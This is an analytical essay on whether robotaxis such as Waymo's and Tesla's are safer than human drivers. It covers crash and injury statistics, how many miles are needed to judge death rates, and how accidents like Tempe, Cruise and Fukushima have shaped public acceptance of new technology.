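A single death adds 160 million miles to the required test distance but does not prove that the car is unsafe. Showing that a car is slightly better than people takes far longer than showing that it is no worse, because the tester must distinguish two similar death rates. RAND estimated that showing a 20 percent improvement would take about 11 billion miles.

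Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not "drive their way to safety" before putting cars on sale. They recommended finding other ways to demonstrate safety and making regulations that could change as the evidence grew. Schneier, in *AI vs. Human Drivers*, cites their work to support looking beyond direct comparisons with human drivers. Waymo avoided part of the problem by carrying paying passengers while it collected the miles, so its fleet is much larger than RAND's hundred test cars.

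Reactors have not run long enough for the rule of three to confirm that they meet the NRC's goal. American plants have run for more than 4,000 reactor-years without a major release, which rules out only rates above about one in 1,300 reactor-years. Confirming the goal this way would take three million reactor-years without a release, or more than 6,600 years for the 451 reactors operating in 2019.

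### Waymo's record on injuries

Injuries are much more common than deaths, so Waymo's cars have driven far enough for a useful comparison of injury rates. Waymo's newest data cover 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five metropolitan areas up to June 2026. The company compares its crashes with police-reported crashes in the same counties. It leaves out freeways and gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most.

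The table shows roughly how many crashes Waymo had and how many human drivers would have had over the same distance. The ranges allow for chance in Waymo's counts but not for errors in the human benchmark.

| Outcome | Waymo's crashes | Expected with human drivers | Reduction | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
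| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |

Waymo also had 7 crashes that injured pedestrians, where human drivers would have had about 93. Its advantage was smallest in rear-end crashes, which made up 88 of its 183 injury crashes. Human drivers would have been expected to have 169 rear-end crashes with injuries.

The largest adjustment is for unreported crashes. A government study estimated that police reports miss 32 percent of injury crashes, so Waymo raised its figure for human drivers. Without this adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74 percent instead of 82. The figure for serious injuries has no such adjustment, but it depends on only three crashes. Waymo also needs a police report to count an injury as serious, and classes the case as "unknown" if it cannot get one. If three more cases proved serious, the reduction would fall from 95 to 90 percent.

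Waymo's researchers have published earlier versions of this comparison in the peer-reviewed journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*. Skeptic's *Driverless Cars and Human Error* summarises two of them. The first covered 7.14 million miles and found 0.6 injury crashes per million miles against 2.8 for human drivers, a reduction of 80 percent. The second covered 56.7 million miles and found 96 percent fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections (95 percent confidence interval 87 to 99 percent) and 91 percent fewer intersection crashes that set off an airbag (76 to 98 percent). The overall reduction has hardly changed while the mileage has grown almost fortyfold, so luck is no longer a plausible explanation.

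Insurance claims support the same conclusion. Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re found that over 25.3 million miles, Waymo's cars had 88 percent fewer property damage claims and 92 percent fewer injury claims than human-driven cars. Compared with only newer human-driven cars, which have better safety equipment, the reductions were still 86 and 90 percent, according to Waymo.

All these studies involved Waymo. The best outside check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) examined the reports that companies had sent NHTSA on 736 crashes between 2021 and 2024. Robotaxi companies had to report even tiny scrapes, so the researchers assessed whether "a reasonable person" would have reported each incident to the police. Only 22 percent met that standard, including 64 crashes of Waymo cars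 without a human driver.

Over about 50 million miles, Waymo's rate of these crashes was 68 percent below that of human drivers, and its rate of injury crashes was 81 percent below. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports reductions of 76 percent in Phoenix, 71 percent in Los Angeles and 35 percent in San Francisco. In Austin, Waymo's rate was 4 percent higher than human drivers', but that figure is based on very few crashes.

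Deciding what a reasonable person would report is subjective, and the IIHS had to rely on Waymo for the number of miles. But its injury figure is almost the same as Waymo's, even though the IIHS used a different method and did not adjust the human crashes for under-reporting. Its results do not apply to freeways, which account for 22 percent of human drivers' police-reported crashes (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

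### Empty cars and other people's crashes

Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor of engineering at Carnegie Mellon University, objects to the injury figures because Waymo's cars drive many of their miles with nobody inside to be hurt. He estimates that a robotaxi is empty half the time and carries one person the other half, while an ordinary taxi carries only its driver half the time and its driver and one passenger the other half. The robotaxi then has a third as many people inside on average, so he would expect a third as much harm to its occupants even if it crashed just as often.

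Driving without passengers must explain some of the reduction in injuries, but not most of it. Airbags go off in empty cars too, and crashes that set off airbags fell by the same 82 percent. A car can also injure pedestrians whether or not it has a passenger.

Another way to check the statistics is to read the crash reports. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* covers the 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that involved a driverless Waymo and either injured someone or set off an airbag. Another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind in 48 of them, and someone hit it from a different direction in another 24. Only one involved a moving Waymo that hit someone or something and might have been at fault. In that crash, a child ran into the road near a school in Santa Monica, and the car braked from 17 mph to 6 mph before hitting the child, who had minor injuries.

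The same review found that Waymo's comparison can miss accidents in which nothing hits the Waymo. In October 2025, a Waymo that was not approved for freeways took a wrong turn onto one near the Golden Gate Bridge and stopped in a traffic lane. After more than two minutes, an SUV swerved around it and hit a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. Neither vehicle touched the Waymo. Waymo leaves such crashes out of its comparison because police reports on human drivers also leave out vehicles that nobody hit. Applying the same rule to both could still favour robotaxis if they stop in strange places more often than people do.

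There is also a dispute about which human drivers to use as the benchmark. *More On Robotaxis* (DSHR's Blog, 2026) argues that robotaxis mostly replace professional drivers, who are safer than average. It cites a 2006 New York study that found taxi and livery drivers crashed a third less often than other drivers. If the same were true in Waymo's cities, the 82 percent reduction in injury crashes would shrink to about 73 percent.

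In July 2026 a report from Hunter College and the campaign group Open Plans found that Waymo's rate of crashes causing death or serious injury was 1.5 times that of New York's professional drivers. Within days, the publishers withdrew the safety analysis because of discrepancies in the city's data. Changing Lanes, a transport newsletter, had pointed out that a single incident made up a third of the case against Waymo. Comparing Waymo with professional drivers is a good idea, but nobody has yet done it with reliable data.

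### Zipper, Koopman, Piper and Lee on deaths

Zipper (2026), in *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, questioned the whole safety case. Several researchers he interviewed said Waymo had not yet proved that its cars were safer than human drivers. Henry Liu of the University of Michigan said he had seen no "unbiased, transparent analysis" and lacked the raw data. He also noted that Waymo drove mostly on streets with speed limits of 35 mph or less.

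Matthew Raifman of the University of California, Berkeley, looked only at deaths. Waymo's cars had by then driven 127 million miles and been in two fatal crashes, though they were not directly responsible for either. That is one fatal crash per 63.5 million miles, which looks worse than the American average of one death per 80 million.

Kelsey Piper replied in The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers*. She showed that Raifman compared miles per death for human drivers with miles per fatal crash involvement for Waymo, which makes Waymo look worse. Suppose two cars each drive 100,000 miles and then collide, killing one person. Together they have driven 200,000 miles per death, but each has driven only 100,000 miles per fatal crash involvement. Piper calculates that human drivers are in a fatal crash about once every 56 million miles, so Waymo's record was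 slightly better than theirs.

The Argument also gives Koopman's way of counting, which divides each death among the vehicles involved. One of the two crashes involved three vehicles and the other seven, so Waymo's share was 0.33 + 0.14, or 0.47 deaths. The expected number at the human rate was about 1.6. Piper's correction is right, but as she says, neither method can prove much with two crashes.

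At least one more person has died since. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026) reports that in August 2026 a car in Dallas struck a man and knocked him into a Waymo in the opposite lane. That makes at least three fatal crashes in more than 300 million miles. At Piper's rate, human drivers would have had five or six over the same distance. But a fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have three or fewer about one time in five, so the difference could be due to chance.

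The national average may also be the wrong benchmark for deaths. Piper points out that San Francisco's streets are more dangerous than the average American road, which is true for crashes and injuries. But the death rate per mile is about one and a half times as high on rural roads as on urban ones, mainly because of speed. A robotaxi that stays in cities should therefore be involved in fewer deaths per mile than the national average, even if it drives no better than a person.

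Both sides agree that there is too little data on deaths. For this reason, Waymo does not publish a separate comparison of deaths, and The New Republic's *Waymos Aren’t Going to Solve Traffic Deaths* reports that the company has retreated from a claim that it was already reducing deaths. The two sides disagree about how much the injury data should count in the meantime. Koopman told the magazine that robotaxi companies that want to claim their cars are safer than people "don't have the data yet." Piper thinks that a car that rarely injures anyone will very probably kill fewer people too.

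Piper has the better argument about crashes and injuries. The evidence that Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers on city streets was already strong in January 2026, when Zipper wrote that nobody knows whether robotaxis or human drivers are more likely to crash on similar trips. The IIHS study has since strengthened that evidence. Koopman is right to treat deaths separately, because a car could avoid hundreds of minor collisions and still have a rare fault that kills. The injury data make it less likely that such a fault would outweigh the benefits, but they cannot rule it out.

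On Liu's complaint about raw data, Piper asked Timothy Lee, the journalist who runs Understanding AI, whether Waymo was withholding anything important about its crashes. Lee could think of nothing obvious. He agreed that outsiders would be more credible than Waymo's own researchers, but said that "no one else has picked up the baton". The IIHS has since done part of that work. For Understanding AI's *Very few of Waymo’s most serious crashes were Waymo’s fault*, Lee also checked Waymo's statistics against the reports of individual crashes.

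Missy Cummings, the former NHTSA adviser, argues that a company cannot show its car is safe without also disclosing how much its remote staff help. The past crash figures are still valid, because passengers and pedestrians benefit from that help. But the figures could get worse if the company expanded its fleet without hiring enough remote staff, as the San Francisco power cut suggested.

Zipper also warns that safer cars could still cause more crashes if they led people to travel more. If robotaxis were 20 percent safer than human drivers but total driving rose by 30 percent, crashes would rise by 4 percent, since 0.8 × 1.3 = 1.04. On present figures, Waymo's robotaxis have 82 percent fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers, so they would have to drive more than five miles for every human-driven mile they replaced before injury crashes increased. The risk is greater when robotaxis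 replace buses and trains, which are much safer than cars.

### Tesla's robotaxis

There is far less evidence about Tesla. By mid-2026, its robotaxis had driven 380,000 miles without a human supervisor. The company says there were "zero notable incidents", but DSHR's Blog points out that Tesla decides which incidents are notable.

Even if Tesla's cars had driven 380,000 miles without a crash, the rule of three would exclude only rates above 3/380,000, or about 7.9 crashes per million miles. Human drivers have about 4.7 police-reported crashes per million miles, so a perfect record over this distance would not show that Tesla's cars are as safe as an average driver, even for ordinary crashes.

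The record with a supervisor on board is worse. Between July and November 2025, Tesla reported nine crashes in Austin over roughly 500,000 miles. DSHR's Blog cites an estimate that this was between 3.6 and 9 times the human rate, but says people would probably not have reported three of the nine. Counting only the other six gives 12 crashes per million miles, about two and a half times the human rate. With so few crashes, the true rate could be from about 4 to 26 per million miles, so Tesla's cars might be about as safe as human drivers or several times worse.

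Outsiders cannot examine what happened in Tesla's crashes because the company removes the descriptions from the crash reports that NHTSA publishes. Understanding AI found two injury crashes in July 2025 and none from then until mid-March 2026. That is mildly encouraging but means little without the number of miles driven.

Waymo's results are not evidence that Tesla's cars are safe, any more than the safety record of American reactors was evidence that the Chernobyl reactor was safe. Pooling safety records is harder to justify for robotaxis than for reactors, because Tesla and Waymo use different sensors and software, and Waymo has already driven enough miles to be judged on its own.

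### When the software changes

When a robotaxi company updates its software, its recorded miles come from a version that is no longer on the road. Koopman told Zipper that companies should "reset the odometer" after major updates, because a bad update could suddenly make the cars dangerous.

Waymo pools the miles driven by all its software versions, and argues that splitting them would make each result less certain. It adds that recent miles dominate the total because its fleet has grown so fast. More than half of its miles up to June 2026 came after September 2025. Waymo also tests each new version before releasing it.

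The effect of a reset depends on the type of crash. Waymo drove about 17 million miles a month in the spring of 2026. Over that distance, human drivers would have about 64 injury crashes and Waymo's cars normally have about 11, so a large rise in injury crashes would show within weeks. Serious injuries would take longer to judge, because even a month without any would rule out only rates above 0.18 per million miles, barely below the human rate of 0.21. To show that deaths were no more common than the national average, Waymo would need about 240 million miles without one. That would take fourteen months at that pace, and no company keeps its software unchanged for that long.

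Discarding all the old evidence after every update would be too strict. Most updates change little, and the record also reflects things that stay the same, such as the sensors and the company's testing. A sensible compromise would be to give old miles less weight after a major change and watch the common kinds of crash closely. But crash counts alone would not have revealed the school-bus fault of 2025, because the cars broke the law without hitting anyone.

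The rule of three assumes that accidents are independent, and shared software also weakens that assumption. Understanding AI reports that in April 2026 robotaxis from Baidu's Apollo Go service stopped all over Wuhan, China, some of them on freeways, and that several crashes seem to have followed. Millions of uneventful trips are little evidence of how likely many cars are to fail at once, just as years of successful generator tests at Fukushima were little evidence of how the generators would perform in a flood.

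### What would settle the matter

How many more miles Waymo needs to drive depends on how safe its cars are. The table gives the miles the fleet would need for about an 80 percent chance of showing, with 95 percent confidence, that its death rate is lower than that of human drivers. It assumes a human rate of 1.26 deaths per 100 million miles, the figure Piper uses.

| If Waymo's true death rate is lower by | Miles needed |
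|---|---|
| 80 percent | 500 million |
| 50 percent | 1.5 billion |
| 20 percent | 11 billion |

Koopman has suggested one billion miles to The New Republic and two billion to Zipper. Those figures make sense if robotaxis roughly halve the death rate. If robotaxis reduce deaths as much as they reduce injuries, there could be enough data to tell in 2027. At the pace of spring 2026, Waymo would reach 1.5 billion miles in about 2032, but if it has 20,000 cars by the end of 2027 as planned, it could get there around the end of 2028. The benchmark will also change. The American death rate fell to 1.19 per 100 million miles in 2024, according to Skeptic, and each fall increases the miles needed to show that robotaxis are safer.

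Calculation could supply some of the answer sooner. Waymo's researchers reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and simulated their car in place of each driver. Waymo says its car avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver. This is useful evidence about the kinds of fatal crashes that human drivers cause. But it leaves out any new kind of crash that the car itself might cause, just as a reactor fault tree that omits flooding leaves out the accidents a flood could cause.

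Driving more miles will not help much to show safety if only the company can interpret the data. No federal rule requires robotaxi companies to report how far their cars drive, so the IIHS could calculate a crash rate for Waymo, which publishes its mileage, but not for Cruise or Zoox. Teoh and colleagues also warn that researchers will not be able to keep reading every crash report by hand as the fleets grow. To solve both problems, NHTSA could require every company to report its monthly miles by city, road type, software version and whether anyone was in the car. It could also pay an outside group to classify the crashes and measure how often professional drivers have the same kinds. Independent researchers could then judge injury rates on freeways or in snow after a few tens of millions of miles, instead of waiting years for enough deaths to count.

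## Whether accidents turn the public against a technology

Even a conclusive safety record might not win people over, because a single accident can shape opinion more than millions of uneventful miles. Jack Barkenbus, then a visiting scholar at Vanderbilt University, argued for a slower rollout because of this danger in two 2018 essays. One drew on the backlash against nuclear power, and the other appeared in Issues in Science and Technology after the Tempe crash.

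### Barkenbus's argument

Barkenbus thinks the industry is solving a problem that the public does not take very seriously. About 100 people die on American roads every day, but most Americans accept the risk in return for freedom and convenience, and most think they drive better than average. The pressure to automate comes not from drivers but from technology companies, and from carmakers who fear losing their business to them.

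Some self-driving cars are bound to crash while the technology is new. People who had wanted the cars would accept this and expect improvement. But people who had doubts from the start would feel betrayed, because the companies had promised them safety. Barkenbus expects journalists to contrast that promise with the crashes, and politicians to start a movement to "Make America Drive Again". He warns that such a reaction could set self-driving cars back "for decades", and cites nuclear power and genetically modified crops as precedents.

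Barkenbus wants carmakers to begin with driver assistance, such as emergency braking, lane keeping and blind-spot warnings. Owners like these features, and several studies forecast that their widespread use would prevent nearly 10,000 deaths a year. Drivers would get used to giving up a little control, and officials would allow more automation only as companies proved it safe. He cites a carmakers' survey in which drivers with at least two such features looked more favourably on full automation. But people who like new technology are more likely to buy cars with these features, so the survey does not show that the features changed anyone's mind.

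Barkenbus borrows the term "betrayal aversion" from psychology. Jonathan Koehler and Andrew Gershoff, who introduced it in 2003, asked people to choose between two airbags, two smoke alarms or two vaccines. Most preferred the product that was less protective overall if the better one carried a 0.01 percent risk of causing the harm it was meant to prevent. When the researchers replaced that risk with an equal one from another source, most people chose the better product. Barkenbus uses the term more loosely, for anger at any technology that falls short of its promises. Robotaxis also fit the narrower meaning, because their makers present them as a protection against crashes.

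### Dread and the name "nuclear"

Barkenbus also relies on the psychologist Paul Slovic, who studied why people fear some risks out of proportion to the number of deaths they cause. In the late 1970s, Slovic and his colleagues asked several groups to rate the risk of 30 activities and technologies, from bicycles to nuclear power. People also scored hazards on qualities such as whether they were voluntary, controllable, new, or able to kill many people at once.

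Many of these scores rose and fell together, so the researchers used factor analysis, a statistical method that replaces many related scores with a few underlying ones. Two underlying scores accounted for most of the differences between hazards. *Dread risk* combined a lack of control with the potential for catastrophe and death. *Unknown risk* combined newness with effects that are delayed or hard to see. Nuclear power scored near the top on both. The more people dreaded a hazard, the more strictly they wanted the government to regulate it.

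Students and members of the League of Women Voters ranked nuclear power as the riskiest of 30 activities and technologies. A group of risk experts ranked it twentieth and put motor vehicles first. The students and League members ranked nuclear power first even though they estimated that it killed fewer people in an average year than anything else on the list. But many of them thought it could kill more than 10,000 in a disastrous year. Slovic argued that people therefore treat even a small nuclear accident as a warning of something much worse.

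The Swedish psychologist Lennart Sjöberg pointed out that the method's results look impressive partly because it averages many people's ratings, and that it predicts any one person's view much less well. The method also does not show that dread stopped any reactors. Slovic's team collected the first ratings before Three Mile Island, so the accident did not create the dread they measured.

Johnson's *Are You Biased Against Nuclear Power?* describes a more direct test by Ahmed Abdulla, Parth Vaishnav and colleagues. Players of an online game designed a US electricity supply that would cut carbon emissions, using sliders to set the amounts of solar, wind, nuclear, gas and coal power. The game estimated how many people their choices might kill through pollution or accidents. In about half the games, the researchers replaced the energy sources' names with labels such as "Technology 1". Players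 who could not see the names chose the equivalent of 40 more nuclear reactors than players who could.

Everyone saw the same kind of safety information, so the name must have caused the difference. But the word "nuclear" brings to mind waste, weapons and cost overruns, so fear of accidents doesn't explain all of the difference. Some players may also have distrusted the death figures. Abdulla and Vaishnav stress that people who saw the name still chose a good deal of nuclear power. They suggest planners should expect the public to accept about 40 percent less nuclear power than the figures alone would justify, instead of assuming the public will reject it entirely.

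### Reactor orders and the response to Fukushima

American reactor orders collapsed in 1974 and 1975, several years before the accident at Three Mile Island. Utilities ordered only thirteen more reactors from 1975 to 1978 and later cancelled all of them. Voters had not turned against nuclear power by then. In 1976, seven states held referendums on restricting new reactors, and voters rejected the restrictions in all seven.

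Opponents did slow the industry in those years, mostly through the courts, but they had no accident to cite. In 1971 a federal court ruled that the Atomic Energy Commission had to consider the full environmental effects of a plant at Calvert Cliffs in Maryland. The commission had to rewrite its procedures, and this delayed licences for more than a year.

Three Mile Island made it much harder to recover from the collapse. The clearest example is the Shoreham plant on Long Island, which cost more than $5 billion. After the accident, the NRC required an emergency plan for the area around each plant. In 1983 Suffolk County declared that nobody could evacuate its residents safely and refused to take part in any emergency plan. New York's governor supported the county, and in 1989 the owner agreed to close the finished plant, which had never operated commercially. The accident did lead the public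 to stop this reactor, much as one would expect from Barkenbus's argument.

The Fukushima accident gives a broader test, because every country learned of the same disaster at the same time.

| Country | Situation before March 2011 | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | A strong Green party; a phase-out law from 2002, which the government had just relaxed | Closed eight reactors almost at once and the rest by 2023 |
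| Italy | No working reactors since 1990; the government wanted to build some | 94 percent of voters rejected the plan in June 2011 |
| Japan | 54 reactors | Had shut them all by May 2012; began restarting some in 2015 under new rules |
| France | About three-quarters of its electricity from reactors | Set a target in 2015 to cut this to half, then dropped it in 2023 |
| China | A large building programme | Stopped approving plants until October 2012, then resumed on the coast |
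| United States | Few new projects | Licensed the Vogtle reactors eleven months later |

Politics and the available alternatives explain this pattern better than distance does, since Germany is much farther from Fukushima than China is. Germany had a decades-old anti-nuclear movement, and the accident happened two weeks before an important state election, which the Greens won. Germany could also turn to coal, imports and fast-growing renewables. France got most of its electricity from reactors and could not have replaced it quickly, and China's leaders did not have to face voters. The accident did the most lasting political damage where opponents were already well organised and the country could manage without reactors.

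### Polls before and after Tempe and Cruise

AAA, the American motoring club, regularly asks drivers whether they would be afraid to ride in a fully self-driving car. The share who said they would be had been falling before the Tempe crash (Korosec, *Consumer Trust in Self-Driving Car Technology Has Made a Sudden U-Turn*, 2018), but it rose by ten points afterwards (AAA, *American Trust in Autonomous Vehicle Slips*, 2018). AASHTO Journal's *AAA*, Fronteras Desk's *Survey* and Puma's *Fear in Self-Driving Vehicles Persists* report later figures.

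| AAA survey | Drivers afraid to ride | Recent event |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2017 | 78% | |
| December 2017 | 63% | |
| April 2018 | 73% | Tempe crash, one month earlier |
| 2019 | 71% | |
| 2022 | 55% | |
| 2023 | 68% | |
| January 2024 | 66% | Cruise crash, three months earlier |
| 2025 | About 60% | |

The increase in fear after the Tempe crash fits Barkenbus's argument. It was largest among millennials, 49 percent of whom were afraid before the crash and 64 percent after. But overall fear was still lower than in early 2017, before any self-driving car had killed a pedestrian, and by 2022 it had fallen well below its level just before the crash.

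The Cruise crash had no visible effect on the national figures. The largest jump, 13 points, came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, before that crash. Autoblog's *Americans' faith in self-driving cars has tanked, AAA study suggests* (2024) connects the jump to incidents such as a pile-up in San Francisco in November 2022, which a Tesla driver blamed on the car's "Full Self-Driving" software. That software was a driver-assistance system, so if Autoblog is right, robotaxis lost public trust because of a different product's failures. However, one pile-up seems a weak explanation for such a large change.

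AAA's survey results are safer to compare between neighbouring years than across the whole series. The share of drivers who said they were unsure rose from 7 percent in 2018 to a quarter in 2024. Some people who would once have said they were afraid may now say they are unsure.

Support for driverless cars rose in San Francisco after the Cruise crash there, the opposite of what Barkenbus would have predicted. GrowSF's *Autonomous Vehicle Support* (2025) reports that 44 percent of the city's voters supported driverless passenger services and 51 percent opposed them in September 2023, just before the crash. By July 2025, 67 percent supported them and 29 percent were opposed. GrowSF campaigns for robotaxis, but a 2026 San Francisco Chronicle poll that asked a different question also found more support than opposition. Mass Transit's *New poll shows what San Francisco residents really think about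 Waymo cars* reports that 42 percent called self-driving cars a good thing, 18 percent disliked them and 39 percent had mixed feelings.

### People who have ridden in a robotaxi

A Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 U.S. adults in February 2026 found that 71 percent would still be uncomfortable riding in a self-driving car (Bishop, 2026, *5% of Americans say they've ridden in a driverless car*). Among those who had ridden in one, 40 percent would be extremely or very comfortable, compared with 5 percent of everyone else.

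A larger survey in February and March 2026 found a similar gap. *America meets the self-driving car*, by Batur and Pendyala, reports that 72 percent of past riders would be at least somewhat comfortable riding alone, compared with 21 percent of others. Riding experience predicted comfort better than age, income or education did.

People who already feel comfortable with self-driving cars are more likely to try one, so this does not prove that a ride changes people's minds. Only 7 percent of the adults in that survey had ridden in a self-driving car, while about 25 percent felt comfortable with the idea. If the first riders came mostly from the comfortable group, the whole gap could have existed before anyone got into a car. Researchers would have to survey the same people before and after their first ride to learn whether it changed their views.

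Comparisons between cities avoid some of this problem, but they give mixed results. FOX 4's *Poll* (2026) reports that 36 percent of people in Austin thought the cars safe, against 25 percent in Dallas and 22 percent in Houston, where Waymo has far fewer cars. InsideEVs reports that 30 percent of parents in Waymo's service areas would let their children ride in a robotaxi, compared with 12 percent elsewhere. But Los Angeles has one of Waymo's largest fleets, and MyNewsLA's *USC Survey Finds Angelenos Wary of Driverless Cars* (2026) reports that only 9 percent of the county's residents consider the cars safe from crashes, the lowest rating for any form of transport in the survey. Only 5 percent of residents had used a robotaxi in the previous year, so riding in the cars may reassure people much more than seeing them every day.

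The Los Angeles survey also asked about safety from harassment and crime, where robotaxis scored better than Uber and Lyft. Among women, 21 percent considered driverless rides safe in this respect, compared with 13 percent for rides with a driver. Some people may therefore choose a robotaxi to avoid harassment or crime even though they distrust its driving.

### How much safer people want the cars to be

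For *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?* (2019), Peng Liu, Run Yang and Zhigang Xu showed 499 people different levels of traffic risk, some for self-driving cars and some for human drivers, and asked whether each was acceptable. By comparing the levels that equal shares of people accepted, they found that self-driving cars had to be four to five times as safe as human drivers to be tolerated. Half the respondents hoped for a risk about a hundredth of today's.

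Azim Shariff, Jean-François Bonnefon and Iyad Rahwan reached a similar conclusion in 2021 from three studies with 4,566 participants. People demanded very high standards partly because, as Slotkin says, they thought they drove better than average. They also distrusted a machine's judgement more than a person's.

Waymo's cars have 82 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers, which makes them about five and a half times as safe by that measure. That would meet the lower of Liu's two standards. Yet few people in Los Angeles consider the cars safe, which suggests that most people there either have not heard the figures or do not believe them.

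One survey suggests that many people object to robotaxis for reasons other than the risk of a crash. hi-tech.ua's *Robotaxis still not mainstream* reports that 53 percent of 2,081 Americans surveyed in March 2026 said they were unwilling to use a robotaxi, and 42 percent still refused when the question described the cars as completely safe. However, answers to hypothetical questions are a poor guide to what people will do.

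### Koopman on judging each crash separately

Philip Koopman, the engineer who questioned Waymo's injury figures, thinks a better average safety record will not be enough to win over the public. His *Statistically Safer Does Not Really Matter for Autonomous Vehicles* argues that people who read about a crash ask whether they would have avoided it themselves. Most drivers think they are better than average, so they often conclude that they would have, and they give the company no credit for the crashes that did not happen.

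Koopman applies this to the Cruise crash and counts five failures. The car accelerated towards a pedestrian in a crosswalk, did not react when it detected another car hitting her, and braked too late. Neither the car nor Cruise's support staff seems to have called the emergency services. Finally, the car drove off with her underneath it. A careless or shocked human might have done any of the first four, but no reasonable driver would have done the last, and Koopman expects people to find that one hardest to forgive.

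He also imagines self-driving cars that cut annual road deaths from 40,000 to 40, but in which every remaining death is a horror that no human driver would have caused. He allows that the benefit might still justify the cars. He does not expect this extreme case to happen, but it shows how a car could be far safer on average and still risk losing public support.

A London crash in June 2026 shows how quickly people draw conclusions from one event. A human employee was driving a Waymo car when it hit a motorcyclist, the company told James O'Malley (2026), who writes the newsletter *Odds and Ends of History*. Many people who saw a photograph online took the crash as proof that self-driving cars are dangerous.

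San Francisco's recent history is harder for Koopman to explain. In October 2025 a Waymo car killed KitKat, a popular shop cat, and a city supervisor called for voters to have a say over robotaxis. In December the power cut left Waymo's cars stuck in intersections. Supporters still outnumbered opponents by more than two to one in the Chronicle's poll a few months later. This may be because, as Koopman says, opinion is shaped by stories of good rides as well as stories of crashes, and a city where many people take robotaxis produces many stories of pleasant, uneventful rides. But Waymo's software has not yet been clearly at fault in a person's death, which would test public support much more than KitKat's death did.

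### Uber and Cruise left while Waymo grew

After the Tempe and Cruise crashes, the companies involved left the business while Waymo expanded. This suggests that the crashes did not turn the public against self-driving cars in general, which would have hurt every company.

| Period | Uber and Cruise | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Uber stops testing for most of the year after the Tempe crash | Opens a commercial service near Phoenix |
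| 2020 | Uber hands its self-driving unit to Aurora | Opens driverless rides to the public |
| October 2023 | Cruise loses its California permits | Keeps its permits |
| 2024 | General Motors stops funding Cruise's robotaxis | Passes 100,000 paid rides a week |
| 2026 | Uber plans to spend more than $10 billion on robotaxis, with partners | Reports more than 400,000 rides a week in February |

Cruise had expanded in roughly the way Barkenbus warned against. Parker, Guerrero and Melendez (2025), in *How GM's Cruise robotaxi bet derailed, turned into industry cautionary tale*, report that it started services in Phoenix and Austin within 90 days and wanted to be in ten cities by the end of 2023. They conclude that Cruise's handling of the crash did more damage than the crash. When General Motors gave up in December 2024, it cited the time and money needed to expand and growing competition from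 other robotaxis. It would have had little reason to cite competition if the public had rejected the technology.

The crash did make officials more careful with Waymo, but not for long. In February 2024 California's utilities commission suspended Waymo's expansion application for up to 120 days, but approved it on 1 March.

Uber's chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, has made an argument much like Barkenbus's. In August 2026 he said that robotaxis should spread more slowly and deliberately than the AI industry's data centres, which he thinks provoked a "huge public blowback" because companies built them too quickly (Yildirim 2026, *'They've Had Their Fair Share of Issues'*). A slower pace would also suit Uber, which has to catch up with Waymo.

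### Opposition over jobs and streets

Much of the opposition to robotaxis has little to do with crashes. In Washington, DC, Uber is fighting a bill that would allow robotaxis, while Waymo supports it. Uber argues that robotaxis would put ride-hailing drivers out of work. Uber has an obvious commercial interest in slowing Waymo down, but the drivers' worry is real. A better safety record would not reduce that worry and, if anything, would lead to robotaxis replacing drivers sooner.

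In San Francisco, too, unions that represent drivers do much of the lobbying for tighter limits. Opinion there also follows political lines. In the Chronicle's poll, 54 percent of moderates favoured the cars and 10 percent opposed them, compared with 25 percent and 30 percent of progressives. Both groups live with the same cars and read about the same accidents, so attitudes to labour and large companies probably explain much of the difference.

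Robotaxis' use of street space is a separate dispute. Jeffrey Tumlin, who used to run the city's transport agency, complains that they add to traffic, drive around empty and stop in bike lanes. Ride-hailing had caused similar trouble. The city's transport planners found that Uber and Lyft accounted for two-thirds of the growth in traffic between 2010 and 2016, largely by drawing people away from buses and trains. San Franciscans were also disabling robotaxis with traffic cones in protest before the Cruise crash, as Taylor (2023) reported that August in *Victory for fledgling robotaxi industry*.

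People give different answers when surveyed as passengers than when surveyed as citizens. When the Greater London Authority asked Londoners in June 2026 what worried them about using self-driving vehicles, 41 percent mentioned collisions, 25 percent job losses and 6 percent congestion. But *Brits lead the world in hating self-driving cars* (Jervis, 2026) reports that Britons fear job losses most. YouGov's *How do people in eight countries feel about self-driving cars* found that 73 percent of Britons were uneasy about the cars, the highest share of any country in the study, although Britain has had no fatal robotaxi crash to cause a backlash.

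Americans were worried that self-driving cars would lead to job losses before most robotaxi services began. HealthDay's *Most Americans Say They Don't Trust Driverless Cars* (2026) describes an analysis of a 2021 survey in which most people had this worry.

After Fukushima, Germany's Greens used the public's alarm to win limits on reactors that they had wanted for other reasons. Drivers' unions and transit campaigners could do the same with robotaxis after a serious crash, since they are already organised and most cities could easily manage without robotaxis.

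### How Barkenbus's forecast has held up

Barkenbus was right that the public would stay wary. James's *More Americans See Driverless Car Future; Few Show Interest* compares Gallup polls from 2018 and October 2025. The share of Americans who think roads would be safest with only driverless cars fell from 18 to 13 percent, and the share who would own or lease one stayed at 19 percent. Barkenbus was also right that people prefer driver assistance. AAA Foundation's *Trends in U.S. Drivers' Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (2026) found that drivers increasingly chose driver assistance, trusted it and thought it safe.

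But driver assistance did not prepare people for full automation as Barkenbus had hoped it would. The AAA Foundation found that drivers became less comfortable with robotaxis and privately owned self-driving cars over the same years. Barkenbus also treated all driver assistance as a safety measure. Emergency braking does prevent crashes, but in 2024 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found little evidence that systems that steer and control speed for long periods do.

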